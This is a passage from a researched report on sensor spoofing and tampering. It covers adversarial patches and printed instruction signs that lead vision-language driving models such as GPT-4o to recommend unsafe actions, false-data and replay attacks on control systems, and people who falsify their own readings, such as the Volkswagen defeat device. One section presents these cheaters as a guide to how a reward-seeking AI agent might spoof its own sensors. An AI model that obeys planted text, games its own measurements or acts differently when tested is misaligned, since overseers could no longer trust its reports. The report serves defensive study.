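This calculation still assumes that the stretches are independent, but it accounts for where a patch fails. With full access to the model under attack, the RP₂ stickers worked in every frame beyond 25 meters but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 meters. Their average over all distances was 56.8%, but the computed chance of hiding the sign from a car with memory was 6.6%. In transfer attacks on six public models, the average success rate of the three methods was 39.1% per frame but 12.6% per approach.

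The SIB method can also fake signs, with estimated success rates of 87.6% with full access and 64.2% in transfer attacks. These figures come from the formula and from frames that public models analyzed. Faking signs is the easier attack, but the tests on the commercial cars did not include it.

The number of stretches is m = d / (vt), where d is the distance over which the car can recognize the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time the car needs to store the sign. The roof limited the cars to 5 mph. With a distance of 30 meters and a storage time of one second, m is about 13 at 5 mph and a little over 2 at 30 mph. A patch that works in 80% of frames would hide the sign on 5% of approaches at the lower speed and 61% at the higher. The true difference is probably smaller, since the camera's view changes less from one second to the next at low speed, but the tests may well understate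 how well the same stickers would work on a road.

Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car that doesn't store signs resisted all six altered stop signs it faced, while the car that two of them fooled does store signs. Wang and colleagues call memory only "one potential major factor". The simplest alternative explanation is that patches computed on public models often don't work on the software in these cars. The tests can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the cars display only a final result and not what the software detected in each frame.

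### When a lower score doesn't mean a hidden pedestrian

Some published results also exaggerate the danger because the usual accuracy score counts a detection only if its box matches the object's true outline closely enough. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows images in which a patch makes the detector draw several small boxes on a pedestrian, or one box around the upper body. The score drops almost to zero, but the software has still detected a person in the road and the car would still brake. The accuracy figures of Zhu and colleagues may exaggerate the danger in the same way.

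Under a stricter measure, an attack succeeds only if no box touches the person. Cao and colleagues designed a patch for this measure, and its success rate was at most 52% on unfamiliar models and 54% on unfamiliar image collections. The measure still favors the attacker in one way, because an image counts as a success if any one person in it disappears. If each image showed five people, each with a 10% chance of disappearing, about 41% of images would count as successes.

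### Driving systems that read and write text

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, such as a description of a scene or a recommended action with a reason for it. Several groups have tested patches against these models using simulators and photographs.

Fernandez and colleagues tested three driving models entirely in the CARLA driving simulator. They put one patch on a bus-shelter advertisement near a crosswalk and another on a highway billboard. With the patches, the models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without them. At the crosswalk, the share of descriptions that mentioned the pedestrian fell from at least 90% to between 21% and 48%. The models' text remained fluent, and one model described the road ahead as clear.

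Recognizing an object and recommending an action can fail separately. LeapVAD, the model with the best record at the crosswalk, still mentioned the pedestrian in nearly half of the frames but gave the unsafe recommendation in 68%, so it must have done both in some frames.

In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) edited patches into 992 photographs from real drives and asked general-purpose models which object mattered most for the next driving decision. The patches covered about 1% of each photograph and were meant to make the models report a stop sign that wasn't there. They succeeded in 40.3% of photographs with OpenAI's GPT-4o and in 14.5% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. These rates are from mid-2025, and both companies have since released much stronger models.

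*PhysPatch* computed a separate patch for each picture, which assumes that the attacker knows the exact view in advance. The researchers then printed patches for ten street scenes and photographed them there. The edited pictures had fooled GPT-4o in five of the scenes, and the printed patches fooled it in two. Across the four models tested, printed patches worked in one to three scenes. The test did not involve a vehicle. *PhysPatch* also tested software that finds and removes patches, and the best such defense cut the attack's success rate against GPT-4o from 40.3% to 16.8%.

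Attackers can cope with changing views by covering more of the object. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes a computed texture for a vehicle's whole surface, which would stay visible from more angles than a single patch.

A model that can read text can also be attacked with written instructions. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) printed signs with short instructions and searched for the wording and colors that worked best. Not every sign worked. In one street scene, GPT-4o stopped for pedestrians despite a sign that read "Proceed", but followed the same instruction when it was printed in different colors.

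For a physical test, the group blocked a small robot vehicle with another one and photographed the scene through the blocked vehicle's camera. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly output a command to proceed for about 4% of pictures. The rate rose to 88% with a printed sign on the vehicle in front and to 93% with one beside it. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate rose from 17% to 54% and 42%, respectively. GPT-4o's explanations mentioned that the vehicle could hit something if it moved forward, then gave the sign as a reason to go.

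With these signs, unlike with patches, the error comes after image recognition. The camera recorded the sign and GPT-4o read the words correctly, but the model then treated text that anyone could have put there as an instruction. Better image recognition would not prevent this and may make it worse. Burbano and colleagues think their signs carried over to new scenes more reliably with GPT-4o because it reads text better.

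### Planners that score their own routes

Another recent design uses no text. Its planner starts with a fixed list of possible routes for the next few seconds, up to 16,384 in one system. A neural network scores each route from the camera images, and the car takes the highest-scoring one. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, point out that the planners they studied don't check this choice separately. If the safe route leads a dangerous one by a small margin, an attacker only has to change the gap between their scores by slightly more than that margin.

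In tests of four planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, faint changes to the pixels of the front-camera image raised the share of scenes that ended in a collision from 1–11% to 26–51%. The testers had full access to the models. To make these changes on a real vehicle, an attacker would have to intercept the camera's data.

To test patches, the group computed one pattern per planner and edited it onto other vehicles in the recorded images. The effect was much smaller. Collisions rose from 1.3% to 13.6% of scenes for the worst-affected planner and from 9.3% to 10.7% for the least affected. The group did not print the patches, and a printed patch would also have to work under changing light and viewing angles.

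| Study | What it attacked | Where | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fernandez and colleagues | Three vision-language driving models | Simulator | Unsafe advice in about 75% of frames |
| Guo and colleagues | General vision-language models | Edited photographs | False stop sign: 40.3% (GPT-4o), 14.5% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Guo and colleagues | Four of the same models | Photographs of printed patches | 1 to 3 scenes of 10 |
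| Burbano and colleagues | GPT-4o and InternVL | Printed signs, seen by a small robot vehicle | 88–93% and 42–54% of pictures |
| Bouzidi and colleagues | Four route-scoring planners | Patches edited into recorded drives | Collisions up by 1 to 12 percentage points |

### Patterns that only a search finds

Bouzidi and colleagues also tried patches with random colors. These left collision rates almost unchanged for three of the planners and raised the fourth's from 1.3% to 2.2%. They still scored 42% to 55% on the study's "attack success rate", so that measure means little by itself. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, random noise reduced the detectors' accuracy hardly more than a plain gray patch did. A car is therefore unlikely to encounter an effective pattern by accident.

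A search can quickly find a patch that deceives a model if every query returns a result. Fernandez and colleagues needed about 6,000 queries for each patch, without access to the model's inner workings. That is a small number for a computer, and a system that learns by trial and error from a camera-based reward makes far more attempts during training. Wang and colleagues, however, got only one result per drive from the carmakers' software, and testing a single car took more than two hours.

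## What cross-checks between sensors can and cannot reveal

Comparing several sensors can expose spoofing only if the falsification makes their readings contradict each other. An airliner over Iraq kept the right position on its flight computer while its GPS readings were wrong, and a comparison of lidar with inertial data exposed most laser attacks in simulation. But the autopilot of the Royal Majesty compared two positions that had gone wrong together, and the yacht detector missed slow drifts even though the spoofer could not alter the yacht's compass or speed log. Engineers have worked out fairly exactly when a falsification creates a contradiction.

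### False readings that fit together

The best-known result comes from power grids. A control center can't measure everything it needs to know about a grid, so it computes the grid's state from many meter readings. In the linear approximation that operators sometimes use,

z = Hx + e

- x is the list of n unknown quantities that describe the grid's state.
- z is the list of m meter readings.
- H is a table that gives what each meter should read for any given state.
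- e is the small random error of each meter.

Meters usually outnumber unknowns, so the readings can contradict one another. The software finds the state that best fits the readings z by a fixed rule, x̂ = Kz. It raises an alarm if the residual z − Hx̂, the difference between the actual readings and those the estimated state would produce, is larger than a limit τ. The rule satisfies KH = I, so error-free readings give back the true state.

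Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, asked what happens if an attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, where c is any error the attacker would like the control center to believe. The answer takes two lines:

x̂′ = K(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate is off by c, but the residual is the same as before the attack. This is true however large c is, because z + Hc is what the meters would have shown if the grid's state really had been x + c. A GPS forger does the same thing by computing every false distance from one false position. Power engineers already had methods for finding groups of bad readings that mask one another, but all of them started from the same residual test.

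For example, suppose three thermometers measure the temperature of one water tank, and the alarm limit for the size of the residual is 0.5. The best estimate is the average of the three readings, and the size of the residual is the square root of the sum of their squared differences from that average.

| Thermometers shifted by 6 degrees | Readings (°C) | Estimate | Size of residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
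| None | 20.1, 19.9, 20.0 | 20.0 | 0.14 |
| One | 26.1, 19.9, 20.0 | 22.0 | 5.0 |
| Two | 26.1, 25.9, 20.0 | 24.0 | 4.9 |
| All three | 26.1, 25.9, 26.0 | 26.0 | 0.14 |

The alarm sounds when an attacker shifts one or two of the three thermometers, but not when the attacker shifts all three. After an alarm, the software usually discards the reading with the largest residual. When two thermometers have been shifted, that is the correct reading of 20.0, and the two false readings that remain agree almost perfectly on 26.

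In the tank, an attacker needs to control all three thermometers, but larger systems can be much easier to deceive. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) prove that anyone who controls more than m − n meters can always falsify readings without being detected, since m − n is the number of readings left over for checking. Far fewer meters are often enough, because most entries of H are zero in a real grid, so changing one part of the state affects only a few meters. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker who controlled 10 of them could usually give one chosen quantity a chosen false value.

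The attacker has to know H, however, and H changes whenever maintenance or a breakdown takes equipment out of service. Normally only the control center has the current version. Many meters are also in physically protected substations. The linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids, and Liu, Ning and Reiter accept that experienced operators might notice something odd that the software missed. They proved a result about the test and ran simulations of it, but did not attack a working grid.

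### Why half of the sensors is the limit

Detecting that some sensor is giving false readings is easier than identifying which one. If two of four thermometers read 20 and two read 26, at least one pair is wrong, but no calculation on those four numbers can determine which pair to believe.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extended this argument to systems that change over time. They assumed that an attacker controls a fixed set of at most q sensors and can make them report anything. If at most 2q sensors would ever give different readings in two possible states of the system, the attacker can falsify half of those sensors to match the wrong state. The control center then cannot tell which state is the true one, because either could produce the readings with at most q sensors falsified. It can therefore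 be sure of recovering the true state only if every pair of possible states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

No method can be certain to correct false sensors once the attacker controls half of them. With p sensors in total, the most it can be certain to correct is ⌈p/2 − 1⌉, which is one for three or four sensors and two for five. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems reach this maximum if the control center monitors them for long enough, because a difference in one part of the system eventually spreads to the rest.

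"Almost all" is less reassuring than it sounds, because it refers to systems with arbitrary coefficients, whereas engineers build systems in which most parts don't affect one another directly. In the same 1,122-meter test grid, Liu, Ning and Reiter's software took about a tenth of a second to find an undetectable way to falsify at most four meters. By the 2q rule, a single set of readings from that grid can therefore guarantee recovery from at most one false meter. Most pairs of false meters would probably do less damage than the worst pair, but the guarantee has to cover the worst pair because an attacker would choose it.

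Detecting false readings requires fewer sensors than recovering the true state. By the same reasoning, q false sensors always leave a contradiction if every two possible states produce different readings on more than q sensors. As the table shows, one correct thermometer out of three is enough to set off the alarm, although the vote will then reject its reading. Someone who takes the alarm seriously can then inspect the tank. Prior knowledge can also expose a false reading, even when every thermometer agrees. For example, water in an open tank can't be at 150 degrees.

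How much a cross-check can reveal depends on which sensors an attacker can control. Ten GPS receivers within reach of one spoofer are little better than one. On a ship, a radar, a depth sounder and an alert officer add more because each gets its information from a different source.

### Replaying old readings

An attacker needs a model of the system to falsify meters with a = Hc. Mo and Sinopoli (2009), in *Secure control against replay attacks*, studied an attack that doesn't need one. The attacker records the sensor readings during normal operation, then plays them back while doing something harmful. Mo and Sinopoli compare this to intruders looping the video from a security camera.

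The recording is a set of genuine readings, so the sensors agree with one another as well as they ever did. A check that compares readings with a prediction may find a mismatch at first, because the prediction continues from the present while the recording comes from the past. But each new reading corrects the prediction toward the recording. If each correction removes half of the mismatch, less than a thousandth is left after ten readings. From then on, the check raises alarms no more often than on an ordinary day, according to Liu, Mo and Johansson in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey of the subject. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) describes an exception: in some systems the mismatch grows instead, so the check will detect any replay that lasts long enough.

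The one well-documented use of replay in the field is Stuxnet, a malicious program aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders that break easily if the gas pressure inside them rises. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, analyzes an early version that was in circulation by November 2007. This version waited until the plant was running steadily, which could take about 30 days, then recorded the sensor inputs and played them back while it closed valves. It also stopped operators from changing the valves during the attack, according to Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, a shorter account by the security company that found this version.

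*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes the recording as 21 seconds long and played in a loop. It went to the control room screens, any software alarms and the plant's own control program, which kept running on the false inputs but had no effect on the valves. A noisy pressure signal would not normally repeat every 21 seconds, so a simple search for repetition might have exposed the loop, but nobody at the plant had a reason to run one.

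Replay alone was not enough, because separate pressure controllers opened the relief valves and did not depend on the main controller's inputs. Langner thinks, though he is not certain, that Stuxnet overwrote the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these controllers would treat any pressure as normal. The independent paths did not stop the attack, but they made it much harder to build because the attackers had to deal with each one separately, which took detailed knowledge of the plant.

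Langner points out that a later version of Stuxnet, which changed the speed of the centrifuges, did not replay anything, although many accounts attribute the replay to it. This version suspended the normal control program, so the memory from which a screen would read the speeds kept the last normal values. The frozen values looked right because centrifuge speed hardly varies in normal operation. Staff in the hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection, because the attack slowed whole groups of centrifuges from 63,000 revolutions a minute almost to a stop and then sped them up again.

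The extent of the damage from the replay attack is unknown. Langner notes that nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems inspectors reported at Natanz in 2009 could have had other causes. McDonald and colleagues take the later change of method as a sign that the first method had not fully achieved its purpose.

### A secret disturbance

Since a recording can't respond to anything new, a defender can expose it by doing something unpredictable. Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small random amount to every command that the controller sends. If the controller would normally open a valve by 50%, it might open it by 51% or 48%. The plant responds to these deviations, and their echo should appear in the readings. A recording contains the echo of last week's random numbers instead of today's. Engineers call the added signal a physical watermark. (Pulse fingerprinting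 in lidar works on the same principle.)

For one sensor and one quantity, the survey's result comes down to a short formula. Let r be the residual and σ its usual size, so that r²/σ² averages 1 when all is well. Let s be the typical effect of the secret disturbance on the next reading, and α the share of any mismatch that survives from one reading to the next. During a replay,

average of r²/σ² = 1 + 2s² / (σ²(1 − α²))

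The factor of 2 comes from two unmatched disturbances, the old one in the recording and the new one in the prediction. If s is half of σ and α is 0.5, the average rises to about 1.67. A single reading would not reveal this, but over a hundred readings the normal average rarely falls outside 0.7 to 1.3, so the replay would stand out.

The watermark worsens the plant's control even when no one is attacking. Control cost, which usually combines how far the plant strays from its target with how hard the controller works, rises in proportion to s². The extra term in the formula does too, so making the signal twice as visible doubles the added control cost. In one example, *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) uses a watermark that raises control cost by 40%. That figure is illustrative, and a defender willing to accept slower detection could use a weaker watermark.

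Designing the watermark and its detector also requires an accurate model of the plant, which Liu, Mo and Johansson say can be troublesome and costly to get. They describe a method that learns the model while the plant runs. An attacker who sees both the commands and the readings can also learn how the plant responds, compute the watermark's echo and add it to the false readings. Rubio-Hernán and colleagues showed in *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* that the original scheme misses such an attacker, and proposed using several watermarks. They tested the improvement in simulations.

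A more basic gap in the method is that a watermark shows only that a reading responds to the plant's present state, and such a reading can still be false. The spoofer on the White Rose of Drachs added an offset to the yacht's genuine position. If the autopilot had made small secret course changes, the displayed track would have shown each one, a few hundred meters from where it happened.

Some sensors also measure things that their operators can't disturb. The controller of a chemical plant can move a valve and check whether the pressure reading responds, but a weather service can't warm the air at an airport to test a thermometer. Whoever sends the commands also knows what the disturbance is. A plant that falsifies its own readings would know the random numbers, so an inspector who wanted to use this test would have to insert them from outside.

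Liu, Mo and Johansson describe a variant that doesn't worsen control. Each sensor's output passes through a secret transformation, which the receiver reverses. This can expose data replayed or substituted in transit but, like a signature, it protects the data only after the transformation.

### Sound against motion sensors

Inertial sensors are among the most useful checks on GPS, but they have a known weakness even when nobody interferes. A constant error b in the measured acceleration produces a position error of

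½bt²

after a time t. With an error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, this comes to 18 meters after one minute and 1.8 kilometers after ten. Navigation software corrects for such errors by comparing the inertial position with another source, and on most vehicles that source is GPS, which is why a slow false drift is harder to expose than a sudden jump.

Sound can also interfere with accelerometers. The accelerometers in phones, drones and cars contain a tiny mass on springs, and a circuit infers acceleration from how far the mass moves. Researchers had already shown that loud sound at the right pitch could disrupt a drone's gyroscope, a related sensor that measures rotation, and make the drone crash. In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) investigated whether sound could also make an accelerometer report values chosen by the attacker. This would be spoofing, whereas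 the gyroscope attack was closer to jamming.

They tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers and found two ways to do it:

- A filter in the sensor should remove fast vibrations before the circuit samples the signal. If it lets some through, the sampling can turn them into slow ones, much as a wheel on film can appear to turn slowly backward. A vibration of 1,001 cycles a second, sampled 1,000 times a second, looks like one cycle a second. With this method they could make the readings of 75% of the models swing up and down.
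- A very strong vibration can exceed the range of the sensor's amplifier, which then cuts off the peaks on one side more than on the other. The average is no longer zero, and the sensor reports a steady acceleration while lying still. This worked on 65% of the models.

Researchers used a $5 speaker to make a Fitbit count about 3,000 steps an hour that nobody had taken. They also steered a toy car, normally controlled by tilting a smartphone, by playing a sound file through the phone's own speaker. The second case matters more for the question of independence because the attacker would not have to be near the phone, only to get it to play the file.

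These attacks are much less mature than GPS spoofing. In the basic experiments, the speaker was 10 centimeters from the sensor, inside a soundproof chamber, and the group assumes that an attacker can first study an identical device. None of the demonstrations combined an acoustic attack with GPS spoofing. To keep an inertial check from detecting a drifting GPS position, an attacker would have to produce false accelerations of the right size and direction at the right moments, while the vehicle's real motion also affected the sensor. Disabling the check may be easier, because software that discards an accelerometer's readings when they stop making sense will be left with GPS alone.

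Better filters and amplifiers would remove the weakness in new sensors. For existing ones, Trippel and colleagues suggest taking samples at random moments, which turns the false swing into noise, or taking two samples half a vibration cycle apart, so that the false parts cancel. Both remedies work only against the first method, and stopping the second, stronger one requires hardware changes.

### What a signed satellite message proves

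Cryptography offers a check that doesn't depend on other sensors. Galileo has added authentication to its civil messages through a service called OSNMA. A receiver can use it to confirm that the navigation message came from Galileo and that nobody altered it, according to *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* from EUSPA, the EU space agency that operates the service.

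Each satellite sends a short code computed from its message and a secret key, and discloses the key a little later. By the time a forger learns the key, it is too late to use it. The receiver therefore needs no secrets, only a public key to verify the disclosed keys. It also needs to know the approximate time, because a forger could deceive a receiver with a slow clock by using keys that have already been disclosed. IALA's *Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* says that a receiver needs a trusted source of time, accurate to within five minutes, when it starts up.

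OSNMA authenticates the orbit and clock data in the message, but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver also needs to compute its position. It makes forgery harder, but someone who rebroadcasts genuine signals can still give the receiver a wrong position.

A second Galileo service is meant to close part of this gap by encrypting the code that receivers use for timing. The operators began internal tests on December 3, 2025 and planned to encrypt this signal on every satellite within 2026, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*. Encryption would prevent a forger from generating the code in advance. The forger could still rebroadcast the signal immediately, as is possible with military signals, but a receiver with an accurate clock might detect the extra delay.

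Engineers drew up the first plans for OSNMA in 2013, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA*. The satellites began broadcasting it in test mode in 2021, according to Inside GNSS's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA*. The European Commission declared the service operational on July 24, 2025. Many receivers need only new software to use it, ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* reports, and the operators plan to add authentication for GPS messages.

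Adoption of OSNMA so far comes mainly from regulation. EUSPA's *From Testing to Operations* says that OSNMA is mandatory in the new generation of smart tachographs, which record the driving hours and movements of trucks and buses in the EU. EUSPA estimates that market at about 2 million units and expects it to reach 10 million in 2034. It expects almost all relevant European vehicles to have one by 2028, compared with about 10% in North America. The market for receivers that supply precise time to critical infrastructure is under 20,000 units. Users have complained that getting a first position takes longer with authentication and that the service covers only Galileo satellites.

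For a tachograph, the satellite's signature covers only the first part of the measurement chain. It can't show that the antenna was on the truck, or that the device stored the position it computed. A second signature inside the tachograph can protect the stored record, but can't show where the antenna was. The driver and the haulage company, whose hours the tachograph is meant to check, have the easiest access to the antenna.

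## People and firms that falsify the readings they are judged by

A truck driver who wants to hide overtime has advantages over a roadside attacker. The tachograph is in the driver's own cab, so the driver can try a trick, see what the device records and try again. The driver also knows what inspectors look at, and has a reason to repeat a trick that works, because the driver earns money from every week of hidden overtime.

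An agent whose reward depends on its own sensor readings would be more like the truck driver than like an outside attacker, so people and firms that spoof their own sensors are a better guide to how it might behave. The comparison is imperfect because those people knew they were cheating and could go to prison for it.

### Tankers that report false positions

The crew of a ship under sanctions can broadcast a false position over AIS without having to deceive a sensor. Kessler and Zorri explain in *AIS Spoofing* that AIS messages carry no proof of who sent them and that receivers treat the reported position as correct.

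Raymaker and colleagues checked the identity numbers of ships with impossible tracks against American, European and British sanctions lists. They found 16 to 215 sanctioned vessels, mostly oil tankers, that had probably falsified their own positions. The lower figure includes only ships that meet the study's strict 70% rule, while the higher one includes any ship with even one impossible report. Stray errors can also produce such reports, so the number of self-spoofers among these ships is probably well below 215. Both figures may leave out crews whose false tracks looked believable.

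Someone else may have produced some of the false tracks. Other ships had reused the identity numbers of some sanctioned vessels, and anyone with a suitable transmitter can impersonate a ship. Kessler and Zorri report that in June 2021, AIS tracks showed a British and a Dutch warship sailing from Odessa toward a Russian naval base in Crimea, while photographs showed both moored in Odessa.

The best-documented case is the Hyperion, the tanker with false inland positions near Vladivostok. The United States, the EU, Britain and others sanctioned it between January and July 2025. The ship data end in early February, so the false positions date from before most of these sanctions, though the G7 countries and their allies had already imposed an embargo on Russian oil. The false positions appeared only near ports and coincided with real voyages to China.

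A false track hides where a tanker went without leaving a gap in its AIS data. Switching AIS off would have been simpler, but insurers, ports and the societies that certify ships as seaworthy all watch for gaps as a sign of illegal trade, and a tanker can't operate without insurance and access to ports.

Raymaker and colleagues point out that people in the port can see the ship, so the false track is meant for distant observers and has to mislead them only for the short time the ship is near a loading or discharge site. The Hyperion's false positions formed circles on land. Anyone looking at a map would reject them but still wouldn't know where the ship was.

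Detecting a ship's false broadcast position takes a separate source. In December 2021, satellite images showed the tanker Tulip on a different route from the one it broadcast over five days. Kessler and Zorri point out that a false track may already have served its purpose by the time analysts expose it.

### Yarn in the air samplers

China's environment ministry has used automatic monitoring stations to rank the air quality of 74 cities. The stations send their readings every hour to a national center, which publishes them online. The ministry hired an outside company to maintain one station in Xi'an and prohibited unauthorized access to keep local officials away from the equipment.

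In February 2016 that station moved to the roof of a university building. According to a court summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, a defendant named only as Li used the move to get a key and memorize the password to the monitors. Li and others then repeatedly stuffed cotton yarn into the sampling machines, which draw in the air to be measured. The yarn disturbed the airflow, and the particle readings fell.

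The readings were abnormal for about nine days in total between February 18 and March 6. On the evening of March 5, the station's reading for coarse particles fell by 41% in three hours, from 361 to 213, while the average at nearby stations rose by 14%. The next afternoon the station's reading jumped from 188 to 426 within an hour, perhaps because someone had removed the yarn, while readings at the other stations hardly changed.

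The national center noticed unusually low figures during an audit on March 5. Two of the defendants went back on March 7 and 9 to delete surveillance footage. The false readings still went into the ministry's city rankings for February, March and the first quarter. The summary also dates the tampering to March through June, which doesn't fit with the March 5 audit.

In June 2017 a court in Xi'an sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison for disrupting a computer information system. The court reasoned that the sampler was part of the system, so blocking it with yarn counted as interfering with a computer. One defendant argued that he had only acquiesced, knowing what the others were doing and asking for a lower pollution index. The court gave him 19 months. Caixin Global's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018) instead reports seven people with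 sentences in the same range, two of them former environmental protection officials.

Officials in Linfen, Shanxi province, organized a similar scheme on a larger scale. In January 2017 the ministry summoned the city government over its pollution. Two months later Zhang Wenqing, then head of the city's environmental protection bureau, asked an official to find ways to "beautify" the data, according to China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data* (2018). From April 2017 to March 2018, people working for the scheme tampered with six stations more than 100 times. The organizers promised them 3,000 yuan ($460) a month and gave them masks, hats, helmets and gloves to hide their identities.

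According to another China Daily article, the national center reported abnormal data from Linfen in March 2018, and ministry inspectors then found the tampering. That May, a court sentenced Zhang and four others to between six months and two years in prison. Eleven more people received four to six months in a detention house.

The Linfen scheme lasted about a year, while the one in Xi'an lasted less than three weeks. The Xi'an scheme may have ended sooner because the city had 13 state-controlled stations, so a single false one stood out. SHINE's *North China city criticized for environmental offenses* reports that the tampering in Linfen affected all six of the city's stations, in nearly 100 incidents. Comparing stations within the city would then have revealed less, since readings that are all shifted together still agree. But no public account explains which comparison exposed the scheme.

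### A car that recognized its test

According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, every car sold in the United States needs a certificate that it meets the emission limits. Volkswagen and its subsidiaries Audi and Porsche installed software that detected when a car was undergoing the official test and turned the emission controls fully on only then. The test instruments correctly measured emissions that were lower than in normal driving.

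On the road, the emission controls did less, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides if they had 2.0-liter engines and up to nine times if they had 3.0-liter engines. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of cars at about 590,000, from model years 2009 to 2016.

Comparing sensors would not have exposed the cheating. Ten gas analyzers on the test stand would have agreed, because the exhaust there really was clean. The error was assuming that the car behaved the same way elsewhere. If the limits are meant to control pollution on the road, the laboratory measured the wrong quantity, as a thermometer does when it accurately measures a pocket of heated air instead of the room.

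On-road measurements brought the cheating to light. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable analyzers in three diesel cars and drove them over five routes in California. They also had two of the cars tested in a state laboratory. The limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometer.

| Car | Official test cycle in the laboratory | On the road |
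| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, a little over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly rural roads |

The study didn't name the manufacturers, but the researchers' university confirmed in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) that the two high emitters were Volkswagens.

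Some innocent explanations were unlikely. None of the cars showed a fault code. Cold engines normally emit more, but the road tests began with warm engines, while the laboratory cycle included a cold start. Car B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State, but it stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

Thompson and colleagues did not conclude that anyone had cheated, and limited their findings to the three cars. A gap between laboratory and road results shows that the laboratory result is unrepresentative, but not why. In September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration intended to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

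The project that exposed the gap had a budget of about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). A week after its first notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would begin screening for such software in its compliance programs. Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, in addition to a multibillion-dollar settlement over the cars.

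### Ride-hailing drivers who fake their location

Small operators who lack the skill to falsify a reading can buy the means from someone else. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Charged in Multi-Million Dollar Scheme to Defraud Rideshare Customers*, two men supplied altered phones and apps to more than 800 ride-hailing drivers between November 2018 and August 2024. One app, Fake GPS, made drivers appear to be in areas with higher "surge" fares, or in a queue for passengers, when they were elsewhere. The false position came from software on the driver's phone, so the app didn't need counterfeit satellite signals.

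A second app, Screwber, showed drivers the destination and approximate fare of a ride before they accepted it. Prosecutors estimated that the drivers earned more than $40 million from the scheme, or about $50,000 each on average. This total includes rides chosen with Screwber, so the share due to false positions is unknown.

Screwber cost $600 plus $300 a month, according to BK Reader's *Two Accused in Alleged Scam Targeting Uber Drivers and Riders*. Even a driver who subscribed for the whole period would have paid only about $21,000. The sellers also told drivers how to avoid detection, for example by limiting how often they used a false location, so drivers didn't have to understand Uber's checks. Both sellers pleaded guilty and received two-year sentences, according to GDELT Cloud's *Developers of NYC 'Screwber' app sentenced to 2 years* (2026).

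The U.S. Department of Justice's *Revere Massachusetts Man Sentenced Nationwide Rideshare and Delivery Account Fraud* describes a similar scheme in which an app that its users called "the drone" also simulated rides and exaggerated their length. Ride-hailing companies paid for "ghost rides" that never took place.

### Inspection firms that fake the test

The cases from vehicle inspection in China are more recent and involve a greater variety of methods. Private firms test exhaust emissions and record data such as the temperature of the engine oil, which shows regulators whether the engine was warm. In May 2026 Jiaxu, a firm in the city of Datong, put the oil-temperature probe in a jar of hot water and passed the vehicle, according to a penalty decision by the city's environment bureau (*行政处罚决定书*, 2026). The probe recorded the temperature of the water, which was more than 80 °C, instead of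 that of the oil.

A second decision from 2026 found that another Datong firm recorded similar temperatures for four vehicles that month without inserting the probe. The firm's software let users set an oil temperature. The firm also passed a vehicle whose recorded engine speed was zero throughout the test.

The bureau had already caught at least seven firms within ten days in the autumn of 2024. A car's computer reports codes that identify its engine software, and inspectors noticed that cars of different makes had returned the same code. The bureau found that six of the firms, Jiaxu, Kaitai, Dongcheng, Mingxin, Jinxiang and Datong's vehicle inspection center, had connected a device that imitated a car's computer. The seventh, in nearby Yanggao County, had tested a bus in place of five heavy trucks. Some of the false tests took place in April, about six months before inspectors found them.

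Together, the decisions describe at least five ways to get a false pass:

- connecting a device that imitates the car's computer
- testing another vehicle
- heating the probe in a jar
- recording an oil temperature without using the probe
- replacing the required test with a different one

The environment bureau of Changzhi lists eight forbidden practices in an open letter to inspection firms (*致机动车排放领域第三方机构的一封信*), including altering raw data and passing vehicles with sensors raised out of position.

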